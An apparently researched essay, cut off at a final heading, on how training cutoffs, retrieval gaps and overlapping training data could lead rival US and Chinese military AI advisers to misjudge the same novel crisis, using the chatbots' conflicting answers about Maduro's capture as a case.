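# Training cutoffs, novel crises and the simultaneous failure of rival states' AI advisers

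## Language-model advisers and crises outside their training data

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Examples include the American models ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. Armed forces have begun to use such models as advisers. Here, an adviser is a language model that summarises, forecasts or recommends options for officials or commanders, who then decide.

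Language models learn from text that ends on some date, and models advising rival states learn from similar text. A crisis unlike anything in that text might therefore mislead both sides' advisers at the same time and in the same direction.

### What a model learns from, and where the learning stops

Training starts with an enormous body of text, including web pages, books, news, forum posts and computer code. In the first stage, called pretraining, software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model (its weights) until the model predicts the next fragment of text well. The second stage, fine-tuning, uses smaller sets of examples and ratings of the model's answers to turn it into a usable assistant. What the model learns about missile ranges, or about what tends to follow a border clash, is spread across the weights, so nobody can look up a single fact there. A model's prior is what it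 expects from training alone, before it reads any current document.

A model's training cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. A model still in use a year later has the same weights unless the developer has trained it further, and its outdated answers read as fluently as its current ones.

In early 2026, faculty at the US Army War College gave four commercial models the oral examination that the college's senior officers take. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that all four passed, but that ChatGPT cited an outdated Pentagon acquisition process as the current one. Boyce and colleagues do not blame the training cutoff, and a model can make that mistake for other reasons. But it is the kind of mistake one would expect from a cutoff, a status-quo answer that describes the world as it stood when the training data ended.

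A case can fall outside a model's training data for reasons other than its date. The general term for such cases is out-of-distribution, which means they are unlike the data the model learned from, so its past accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on them. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about past naval incidents correctly. That score gives some reason to trust it on the next naval incident, but very little reason to trust it on an attack against satellites. The model may still get the satellite question right, since out-of-distribution means only that the track record no longer applies.

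The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software fetches current documents and adds them to the model's input, so that the model answers from both the documents and what it learned in training. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a modest version for US Army recruiters, a chatbot named Staff Sgt. Star that uses a curated store of approved Army procedures to work out which waiver an applicant needs. A crisis adviser's store would instead hold cables, sensor reports and intelligence summaries.

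Search can correct a model's prior only if somebody has already written the relevant document, the search finds it, and the model lets it override the prior. Even better searching cannot supply a history of how governments respond to a particular kind of strike if no such history exists, although it may find a cable reporting that such a strike took place this morning.

### What an adviser does in a crisis, and who has one

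In the first days of a confrontation, reports reach a headquarters faster than anyone can read them, so the adviser condenses them. Gaps in its training can already do harm at this stage, because it may give an unfamiliar object the name of the nearest familiar one. The staff then wants an estimate of the opponent's next move. The adviser's prior probably matters most here, since the staff's documents seldom reveal the opponent's intentions. Finally, the adviser ranks options for the commander, and any option it leaves out is not discussed.

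So a human makes the decision, but relies on an account of the situation that the model helped to produce. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) calls military AI systems "epistemic actors" because they affect which data count, which patterns get priority and how options reach commanders. OpenAI formally separates advising from deciding. Its Pentagon contracts rule out "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but leave the company free to help inform high-stakes decisions.

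The American plans are official and public. The Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Department of Defense, listed seven priority projects in its January artificial-intelligence strategy. One of them, Agent Network, covers "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the project aims to "compress the time it takes to turn intelligence into informed options for commanders". The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners in the project.

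The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, that are to deploy AI on classified networks. The department announced the agreements on 1 May 2026, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). In September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other vendors' models after a contract dispute. He also said that military users of Maven, Palantir's operations software, liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

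American commanders have access to advisers, and some use them in operational software, but nothing public establishes how much weight an adviser's estimate carries when a commander makes a decision. The widest use is on GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that more than 1.7 million of the department's roughly three million personnel had tried the platform within nine months of its launch. The department lists planning, logistics and paperwork among its uses. One official complained to Vincent that 20 minutes' work with a commercial model at home would take four hours on government systems. On 27 October, Michael ordered a study of how the department can adopt commercial AI on classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

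For China the evidence is mostly procurement notices, in which the military states what it would like to buy. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul's *China’s Military AI Wish List* reviews thousands of requests that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024, including some for AI decision-support systems. More recent notices name particular language models. In January 2026 the military sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen, and a notice of 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range. These details come from a joint investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives, as summarised in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The committees identified no live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security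 Systems*, some Chinese military experts would build the model into the entire chain of command and intelligence, but powerful bodies remain sceptical of its usefulness.

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, told senators in April 2026 that he thinks the Chinese see the value of AI for strategic decisions and for working out an adversary's intentions (The Washington Times, 2026). This is the estimating task described above, though the account of Chinese thinking comes from a rival commander. Chinese doctrine keeps AI in an advisory role. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted the publications affirming that the commander takes the final decision. UNIAN's Ukrainian summary of his article, *Китай хоче замінити генералів штучним інтелектом, і це рецепт катастрофи*, gives the figures as 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025.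 Lim argues that purges are removing the experienced commanders on whom this doctrine depends. If he is right, the officer who receives a bad estimate may be less able to recognise that it is bad.

### Three kinds of novel case

A novel case is a case outside the training data, and it can be outside for three different reasons.

First, a crisis can fall outside a model's training data because it happens after the data ends. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. He is still in office in training data that ends in 2025, and some chatbots at first denied the news. Retrieval works best for this kind of gap because the missing information is a fact that newspapers publish within the hour.

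A crisis can also depend on an object missing from the training data, such as a new weapon. China this year displayed Atlas, an AI-supported system for drone swarms, according to *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية.. جبهة جديدة في سباق التفوق العسكري*, a second-hand account of a US congressional commission's report by the Syrian state news agency SANA. A model trained before the display may contain nothing under that name. Retrieving an article about Atlas would help only somewhat, since a public article is unlikely to contain the numbers a planner needs. Unlike events, weapons can stay secret for years, and a later training cutoff doesn't help if nobody has written about the weapon publicly.

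The remaining kind is a situation whose structure has no precedent. An example would be a nuclear-armed state losing its early-warning satellites in the middle of a conventional war, to an attacker it cannot identify. A model's training data may include a great deal about satellites, nuclear doctrine and unattributed attacks, and even essays that speculate about this combination, but it cannot include how such a crisis ended, because none has occurred. A later training cutoff would not fix that, and human experts have no record of such a crisis either.

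Real crises will combine the three gaps. A war that breaks out after the cutoff may well also involve a new weapon and a new situation, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which gap caused the failure.

### The claim in three steps

The worry about rival advisers runs together three statements that need separate evidence:

1. Both advisers are blind to the same thing: neither model's training data contains it.
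2. Both advisers fail at the same time, giving wrong answers about the same case. This is joint failure.
3. Both err in the same direction. For instance, both overrate the other side's readiness to attack.

There is some evidence for the first step. Developers in both countries can use the open internet, and some Chinese systems are partly derived from American ones. Chinese military researchers have reportedly used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. This is one state's judgement of its rival, but it concerns the commercial model families that also appear in the Chinese military's notices.

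Advisers with the same gap in their training data do not necessarily fail together, however. Suppose neither model was trained on any data about a new missile. The state that built the missile can add the technical files to its own adviser's input, but its rival cannot, so only the rival's adviser fails. An adviser can also be right by luck. A model that predicts restraint by default will be correct whenever the opponent holds back, regardless of what information it has.

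Joint failure can also arise without any common gap, simply because the case is hard for any adviser, however built. This is shared difficulty, as distinct from shared origin, in which advisers fail together because they learned from similar data or by similar methods. The two are easy to confuse because either can make joint failure more common. If each adviser is wrong in one case out of five and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of cases, or one in 25. If their errors always coincide, both are wrong in one case out of five, five times as often, although neither adviser has become less accurate. But in a class of novel cases where each adviser is wrong half the time, even independent errors would produce joint failure in one case out of four. A cluster of joint failures in novel crises would therefore not by itself establish shared origin. The distinction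 matters in practice because a government can reduce shared origin by buying a differently built model, but doing so would not reduce shared difficulty.

Simultaneous failure also does not determine whether a crisis escalates or calms. Each adviser is assessing the other side's government, so two advisers that make the same error misjudge different governments. If both overrate hostility, each staff reads the other's precautions as preparations for an attack. If both expect the opponent to back down, each side may press on until neither can back down. If the errors run in opposite directions, one side is alarmed and the other does not notice that it is causing alarm. A shared error could also calm the crisis, for example if both advisers exaggerated the damage that fighting would do. Some simulated crises have ended with models choosing escalation, but the third step of the argument needs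 evidence about novel crises in particular.

Published sources have mostly addressed only parts of this worry. Michael told Vincent that the Pentagon had made a mistake in relying on a single model, but his concern was that the model might fall behind its competitors. Liu (2026) reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the Chinese army's newspaper has warned about AI sycophancy, meaning models that alter facts to suit the user's biases. Lim worries about officers who falsify the data on which military AI depends. All three describe one side's adviser going wrong, without considering what happens when the opponent's adviser also goes wrong over the same case. No published study appears to have tested two rival advisers in a novel crisis and checked all three steps.

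## How training cutoffs arise and how far those of rival models overlap

Whether two rival advisers both lack information about an event depends on where each model's knowledge stops. The developer's documentation gives a single date, but the actual limit is seldom that simple.

### From web page to military network

Most pretraining text starts as a copy of the web. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes large snapshots of public web pages, known as dumps. A dump made this month includes pages that nobody has updated for years and lacks everything people will write next month about this month's events.

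Developers then filter out junk and try to remove duplicates. This work is slow, so they often reuse collections that others have already cleaned. One popular collection, C4, comes from a single Common Crawl dump of April 2019. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the training data of three models released in 2023 and 2024.

Pretraining runs for weeks or months on a fixed dataset. Fine-tuning can add some newer facts, because developers gather the example conversations and ratings later. A stated cutoff may therefore cover only pretraining, and its meaning varies between developers, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025). Teaching a finished model a year of news is harder, because new training can damage what the model learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik,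 Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason developers rarely make major updates between releases.

More time passes before release, while the developer tests the model. Google gives June 2024 as the cutoff of its Gemini 2.0 Flash model and released it on 11 December 2024, so the model was already more than five months out of date at release. Paleka and colleagues find that the gap between cutoff and release has been shrinking. They also point out that the release date is the only firm limit on what a model can have learned, provided the developer does not change the weights afterwards.

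Deployment on military networks adds a further delay. Microsoft needed 18 months to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available in its cloud for top-secret American government work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War told its digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. "The Department cannot be working off models that are months or years old," it wrote. It also created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements that delay deployment, unless they are set by law.

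So far the department has moved more slowly than that. It agreed in February 2026 to put ChatGPT on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform, and OpenAI expected a July launch (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI to Launch ChatGPT on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in July*), but ChatGPT went live on 31 August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing, and *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Military Times, 2026) says such testing involves the National Security Agency and the Defense Information Systems Agency. Politics can also cause delays. Officials had promised Anthropic's Claude for the same platform in December 2025, but the contract dispute with the company derailed the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

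The department took these six months or more to admit a new supplier. Replacing a model from a supplier already on the platform may be quicker, and *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the department is testing AI agents that would do some of the security paperwork. But a crisis adviser would run on a classified network, where the GPT-4 case suggests longer waits.

Meeting the 30-day target every time would still leave the adviser out of date, because the 30 days start at the model's release. A network that installed Gemini 2.0 Flash 30 days after its release would have received a model whose knowledge ended more than six months earlier. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a Chinese military unit with suitable servers can install a new version without the company's help, although it may still need official permission.

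### Stated and effective cutoffs

Cheng and colleagues define a model's effective cutoff for a changing text as the date of the version it mostly learned, which can differ from the cutoff its developer states. They imagine somebody who asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, unaware that it learned the 2022 tax rules.

Their test relies on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a given text. For a text of N fragments,

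perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to fragment i after reading the fragments before it. A model that gave every fragment a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Lower values mean better prediction, and models predict text especially well if they saw it, or something close to it, in training.

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions, from April 2016 to April 2023, of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles. They measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version, dropped the extreme values and averaged the rest by month. The month with the lowest average was the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

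Models trained on the Pile, an open collection with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, best predicted the Wikipedia versions from that month, as expected. RedPajama's training data includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, yet it best predicted the versions from mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for near copies of the same articles and dated each one by the version it most resembled. More than 80% of RedPajama's Wikipedia documents turned out to be from versions older than 2023. They found two causes:

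- New web dumps contain old pages. A Common Crawl dump from 2023 includes many Wikipedia versions going back as far as 2016, some of them copied onto other websites.
- Duplicate removal works badly. The software misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers, so an article from 2019 may survive several times over while the current version appears once.

The Pile's makers deliberately included the Wikipedia copy three times, which made it possible to check this explanation. A model trained on a version of the Pile without the repeats had an earlier and less sharply defined effective cutoff.

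The same test on New York Times articles showed no comparable lag. The models' perplexity rose in early 2020, when their web data ended. Newspapers rarely rewrite articles after publication, so old versions do not pile up in the training data. Because of this difference, an AI military adviser might be up to date on last year's border clash but still describe a treaty, a chain of command or a purchasing procedure as it stood several years ago.

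These were open models from 2024 or earlier, and the method requires a model's internal probabilities, which the developers of closed models generally do not provide. Pęzik and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the models questions. They gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a DeepSeek model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and picked 1,713 by hand, or about seven for each week. They kept questions whose answers a model could hardly have guessed before the news broke, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Each model answered from memory, and a second model graded the answers from 0 to 2. The researchers then used a statistical procedure to look for dates at which the average grade dropped. Two human graders largely agreed with the model's grades.

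Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, fits the simple picture of a cutoff. Its average score was about 1.7 until late 2024, then fell close to the cutoff date that xAI states. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dropped twice, averaging 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 roughly matches the end of the model's knowledge, but the model's answers had been getting worse for nearly two years by then. Some of this decline may be caution, since the model declined to answer almost half the questions from the middle period.

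Pęzik and colleagues suggest that partial cutoffs like this one correspond to different training phases, for example a main body of text ending in early 2023 and a smaller, more selective update later. There is some reason to doubt this, because in their results at least eleven models from nine developers, in the United States, China and elsewhere, have their first drop in the same two weeks of February 2023. It would be odd for so many developers to end a training phase at the same time. The questions may become harder from that point, or the developers may have drawn on a common source that contains less text from then on. The second possibility would be an instance of shared origin, but the benchmark results are consistent with both explanations.

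A stated date can also be too early. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff of GPT-4o, and the model usually denied knowing about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the meeting's correct date and place. They concede that it may have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.

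An officer also cannot establish a model's cutoff by asking it. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, but OpenAI says it is July 2024, and Pęzik and colleagues measured it as September 2023.

### Why the last months are thin

People keep writing about an event long after it happens. Suppose a naval clash produces 1,000 web pages in its first month and 200 in every month after that. A snapshot taken after one month holds 1,000 pages about the clash, compared with 5,600 after two years. The early pages will also contain more rumours and mistaken first reports. Every model's training data therefore includes only a small and unreliable sample of what people will eventually write about the months just before its cutoff.

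For *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) built some 20,000 questions whose correct answer had changed at least five times or so since 2000, such as who holds a certain title. Meta's Llama 2 had a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers matched the facts of 2019 better than those of any other year. Zhao and colleagues speculate that this is because recent years take up less of the training data.

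Scarce data cannot be the whole explanation, however. After further training on questions with 2022 answers, Llama 2's score for that year rose by up to 62%, and this held for questions outside the extra training. The model had evidently learned a good deal about 2022 that it did not use by default. Newer models may be better at preferring recent facts, but the shortage of text about recent months would still affect them.

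A crisis adviser that knows little about the last months before its training cutoff is at a disadvantage when a crisis breaks out soon afterwards, because the exercises, ultimatums and troop movements that led up to the crisis took place in those months.

### How far the gaps overlap

Let *a* and *b* be the effective cutoffs of two rival models and *t* the date on which their governments consult them. Both models miss everything between the later cutoff and *t*. Only the model with the earlier cutoff misses the period between the two cutoffs:

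- shared gap = t − max(a, b)
- one-sided gap = |a − b|

The table shows cutoffs for models released in 2025, as Pęzik and colleagues compiled them from developers' documentation and their own measurements. Newer models will have later cutoffs, but the same arithmetic applies.

| Model | Country | Cutoff the developer states | Measured drops in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | United States | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
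| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | United States | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | United States | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | United States | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | China | none published | July 2024 |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | China | none published | March 2024, January 2025 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | China | July 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |

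The Chinese models' last measured drops in accuracy run from July 2024 to January 2025, within the American models' range of September 2023 to January 2025. The benchmark gives no usable date for Qwen, which the Chinese military has also sought, because the only Qwen model tested, a small one, answered almost no questions from any period correctly.

When Maduro was captured on 3 January 2026, about 78% of the period missing from DeepSeek-V3.1's knowledge was also missing from Grok 4's. Grok 4's first measured drop, on 18 November 2024, agrees with xAI's stated cutoff. DeepSeek publishes no cutoff, so it must be estimated from the measured drop on 22 July 2024. On these dates, neither model covers the 411 days from 18 November 2024 to the capture. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone also lacks the preceding 119 days, which include the 2024 American presidential election. If both governments kept the same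 models for another year, the shared gap would grow to 776 days and the one-sided gap would stay at 119, so the shared portion of DeepSeek's gap would rise to 87%.

If the American side had switched to a model with an effective cutoff of 1 October 2025, the shared gap would have shrunk from 411 days to 94, and the one-sided gap would have grown to 436. The American adviser would have had far more information than its rival about the months before the capture. But the capture would still have fallen in the shared gap, as it would for any model that a government had installed before that morning.

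Two models can share a blind spot about a sudden crisis without sharing any training data. A model trained only on American newspapers and one trained only on Chinese newspapers would both contain no information about a war that starts tomorrow. The first step of the argument about rival advisers, that they have a common blind spot, therefore holds almost automatically for recent events. Such a blind spot is also no evidence that the models have a shared origin.

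Faster updates give an adviser more recent training data on the events leading up to a crisis. Suppose a model's training cutoff is five months before its release and the network replaces the model every six months. With a 30-day installation delay, the adviser's cutoff is always between six and twelve months in the past. With the 18 months that GPT-4 needed, it is between 23 and 29 months in the past. The additional 17 months could include a change of government, a new alliance or the first public display of a weapon. If only one side updates quickly, its adviser's training data will cover these events, but somebody will need to supply the information to the rival's adviser. This could make the two advisers' errors less alike, though neither would have training data on the crisis itself.

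In a war that lasts a year or more, however, one government may install a model whose training data covers the opening months while its opponent still uses a model trained before the war.

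## What models do with events after their cutoff, with and without current documents

No installed model has training data on a crisis that begins today, so an AI adviser's advice to the staff depends on how the model responds to new events and on which documents it receives.

### Answering from memory

Suppose somebody asks a model whose training data ends in mid-2024 about the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria that December. Without documents, the model can respond in four ways:

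- It can give the status-quo answer and describe Assad as Syria's president.
- If the question mentions his fall, it can deny that he fell.
- It can accept that he fell and invent the details, such as who replaced him.
- It can abstain, for example by answering that the event lies beyond its training data.

The status-quo answer is usually right, since most governments in office last year are still in office today, but it fails when something has changed. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) tested T5, an older Google model, which they had trained on answers from 2018. By 2021, 48% of their test questions had a different answer. The model scored 36.0% against the 2018 answers and 17.4% against the 2021 answers.

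Its confidence also matched its accuracy less closely. The expected calibration error doubled from 0.13 to 0.26. Zhang and Choi calculated this error by sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence and averaging the gap between average confidence and accuracy across the groups.

Newer models often decline to answer questions about events after their cutoff. In *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), Meta's Llama 3.3 70B declined about half of the open-ended questions about such events. In other tasks, it often answered as if the event had never happened. Slocum and colleagues attribute this to having chosen newsworthy events, such as Assad's fall. These tended to be surprising, so a history without them looked more plausible. Crises are often surprising too, so a model that answers with the most likely history will tend to miss them.

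Developers can train models to abstain. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses a fictional timeline and a model with a stated cutoff of December 2035. For each question about an invented event, the training data pairs a good answer with a bad one, and training makes the good one more probable. The bad answer is always a confident story about the event. For an event dated before the cutoff, the good answer is that the model has no record of it; for a later event, the good answer is that the model cannot know.

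If a model has no record of a supposed event in 2020, that is some evidence that the event never took place, but having no record of an event this morning is no evidence either way. To tell these cases apart, an AI adviser needs to know today's date and its own training cutoff, and models are often wrong about their cutoffs.

A model that declines to answer a question may still make errors in its response. *PhantomBench* (2026) examined 64 responses in which models had declined to answer questions about things that do not exist. The model went on to make specific claims about related things in 23 of them, and 11 of the 64 contained false or invented information.

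### The morning of 3 January 2026

The capture of Nicolás Maduro became an unplanned test of how chatbots handle a sudden event. An Associated Press report by Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026), stamped 8:35 a.m. Eastern time, reported the American strike and the announcement that US forces had flown Maduro out of the country. A little before nine, Wired asked four AI services why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, Wired used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as Perplexity, a search service built on language models.

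ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." It said Maduro was still in power and attributed the user's confusion to sensational headlines, misinformation and talk of sanctions. Perplexity rejected the question's premise as unsupported by credible reporting. It said Maduro was president "as of late 2025" and that contrary claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Marcus, whom Wired had asked for an explanation, writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini got the news right.

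Wired called the wrong answers expected behaviour for models with a training cutoff, which was September 2024 for the tested version of ChatGPT. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes this. All four services' training data predated the raid, so a cutoff cannot explain why two were right and two were wrong. Claude and Gemini must have taken the news from the web. When Columbia University's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, it searched and answered correctly. The Tow Center concludes that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches.

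The correct answer on 5 January may also be explained by a patch from OpenAI, which Marcus suspected after finding the error gone within a couple of hours. But a patch would not explain why ChatGPT still treated reports of the capture as speculative in a separate test by Republic World (2026) that day, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed them. This fits the Tow Center's account better, although the two tests may have used different wording or versions. To explain Perplexity's error, a company spokesman told Wired that its software had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and may therefore have spent less computing power on it.

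Four answers to one question are a small sample, and all four services are American. Still, the test shows that advisers can share a blind spot without failing together. All four models had the same blind spot, but only one of the six possible pairs, ChatGPT and Perplexity, failed together. In four other pairs, one service was right and the other wrong because of differences in retrieval.

### How retrieval fails before the model reads anything

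Searching costs money and slows the answer, so AI companies use automated routing to decide when to search. The routing estimates from the question and its context whether the model needs fresh information. The companies do not publish how this works. The Spanish newspaper Levante-EMV suggests in *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) that free versions are especially likely to skip the search to save time.

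Zhang and Choi worked out a rule that could guide such a decision. Let *d* be the time for which a fact of a given kind usually stays true, and *m* the time since the end of the training data. If

m > d,

the software should trust the model's answer less, and it can search instead. Zhang and Choi trained a small model to predict *d*, and adjusting confidence in this way cut the calibration error by 50 to 60%.

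The rule works for facts that expire on a rough schedule, such as who plays for a football team, but it would have missed the raid on 3 January 2026. ChatGPT's training data was then about 15 months old, and a Venezuelan presidential term lasts six years, so *m* was far below *d*. The usual lifetime of a fact does not predict sudden events. The wording of a question can still prompt a search, and a question about an invasion should do so.

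Next, the search has to find the right pages. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* tested whether eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, could identify news articles from 20 publishers. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, according to FlowingData's *Testing citation skills and overconfidence of AI chatbots* (2025). Perplexity was wrong on 37%. Some tools invented links, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. The test used the tools available in March 2025, and identifying the source of a passage is harder than finding out that a president has fallen.

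The retrieved text then has to fit into the model's input. Software usually passes on a handful of extracts, and irrelevant ones can make the model's answers worse. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes an experiment with six models that could answer certain questions correctly from memory. When an unrelated passage was placed before the question, the models failed to give the answer they had learned in more than 60% of cases. An adviser that receives ten cables about the wrong port may therefore do worse than one that receives none.

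The extracts can also contradict each other. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this problem from conflicts between a document and the model's memory, and from contradictions within the memory itself. Documents often contradict each other in the first hours of a crisis. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* shows that on 3 January, forged photographs of Maduro under guard circulated alongside accurate reports of his capture.

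### When a document contradicts the prior

The right document may reach the model but contradict what the model learned in training. To test how models handle this conflict, researchers write passages that contradict the answers a model would give from memory, then count how often the model follows the passage.

In the simplest version of the test, models nearly always follow the document over their trained answer. *Three Regimes* gave five models a single passage without first prompting them to recall their own answer. Four of the five followed the passage in 97 to 100% of cases where their confidence in the trained answer was low, and in 94 to 99% where it was high. A 2024 experiment that it cites found a rate of 96% when the contradicting text was fluent. Cruder tests had merely swapped one name for another, which produced text that looked implausible.

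*Task Matters* (2025) compared models' performance on tasks that demand different amounts of knowledge, using passages that agreed or disagreed with what the models had learned. Disagreement hardly mattered when a task needed almost no knowledge. When a task required the model to use knowledge from the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its training. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, had the largest drop. It scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradicting passage than with one that agreed with its training.

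These findings are compatible because repeating what a document states is easier than reasoning from it. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave models multi-step questions that required combining new information with stored knowledge. The models often relied on stored knowledge alone. Extra training was a poor remedy because it often damaged their existing knowledge.

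A crisis staff asks its AI adviser for both summaries and estimates. If a cable reports that the opponent's president is in custody, the adviser will probably include that in its summary. To estimate who now controls the opponent's missile forces, it must combine the cable with what it learned about that country's constitution and army, and it may reason as though the president were still giving orders. An officer who checked only the summary, which would be correct, would then miss the error in the estimate below it.

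A model that accepts a claim from a document may also drop it when questioned. Slocum and colleagues had a model write 20 instructions that presented a false fact as convincingly as possible, and used the most effective one. Llama then applied the false fact when it wrote code or made rough estimates, but often dropped it when told to scrutinise its beliefs or during a four-turn debate with another model. When the researchers instead used tens of thousands of synthetic documents to train false facts into the weights, those facts mostly survived the same tests.

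Models are right to drop a false fact, so this experiment does not show that they abandon true ones. But a true and surprising report reaches an adviser the same way, through its input, while its weights favour the old state of the world. An officer who asks "Are you certain?" might push the adviser back towards the status-quo answer. There is also no obvious internal switch that would make a model rely on its documents. *Memory vs. Context?* describes research on network components that favour either memory or the input, some of which swap roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly.

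### True reports that look false

An adviser also has to judge whether a startling report is true. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos*, built a system that used two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o to check news videos. One copy judged each video from its content alone, and the other from evidence it found by searching the web, with up to five extracts returned per query. A small trained model then combined their verdicts.

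The published counts show how each copy did on its own, on a set of Chinese videos and a set of English ones:

| | Chinese set | English set |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine videos that the content checker called fake | 14 of 238 (6%) | 72 of 200 (36%) |
| Genuine videos that the searching checker called fake | 95 of 238 (40%) | 101 of 200 (51%) |
| Fake videos that the content checker caught | 153 of 304 (50%) | 54 of 99 (55%) |
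| Fake videos that the searching checker caught | 217 of 304 (71%) | 85 of 99 (86%) |

Searching helped the model catch fakes, but it also made the model reject far more genuine videos. Luo and colleagues examined individual errors and found that the searching checker had treated missing evidence as proof of fabrication. They point out that an accident may get little coverage in English, or that local outlets may describe it in other words. The content checker, by contrast, tended to reject videos of unusual events. It rejected a genuine video of a construction worker impaled by a steel bar because it rated such an accident highly improbable.

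The small trained model corrected many of the errors. After it combined the two verdicts, the system rejected 54 of the 238 genuine Chinese videos and 22 of the 200 English ones. But the small model was trained on labelled examples, and a military adviser will have few labelled examples of the first hour of a war. GPT-4o is also an old model, and current ones may search more persistently.

The chatbots' answers about Maduro show the same pattern outside the laboratory. Levante-EMV reports that ChatGPT denied the raid for most of the day, and that people on AI forums described chatbots dismissing even screenshots of real news as fakes. Those accounts are unverified. Of the services, Perplexity came closest to mistaking a real crisis for fiction when it suggested that the news came from "hypothetical scenarios". No account of that day describes a chatbot treating the news as a test of itself.

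Some suspicion is useful because governments spread false reports. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and researchers from the monitoring company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had pushed since December 2025. The chatbots handled them surprisingly well, but some AI summaries in search engines deserved more caution. A chatbot that dismissed every startling story would also do well on these questions, so a test for crisis advisers would need to include startling stories that are true.

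### Forecasts without a remembered outcome

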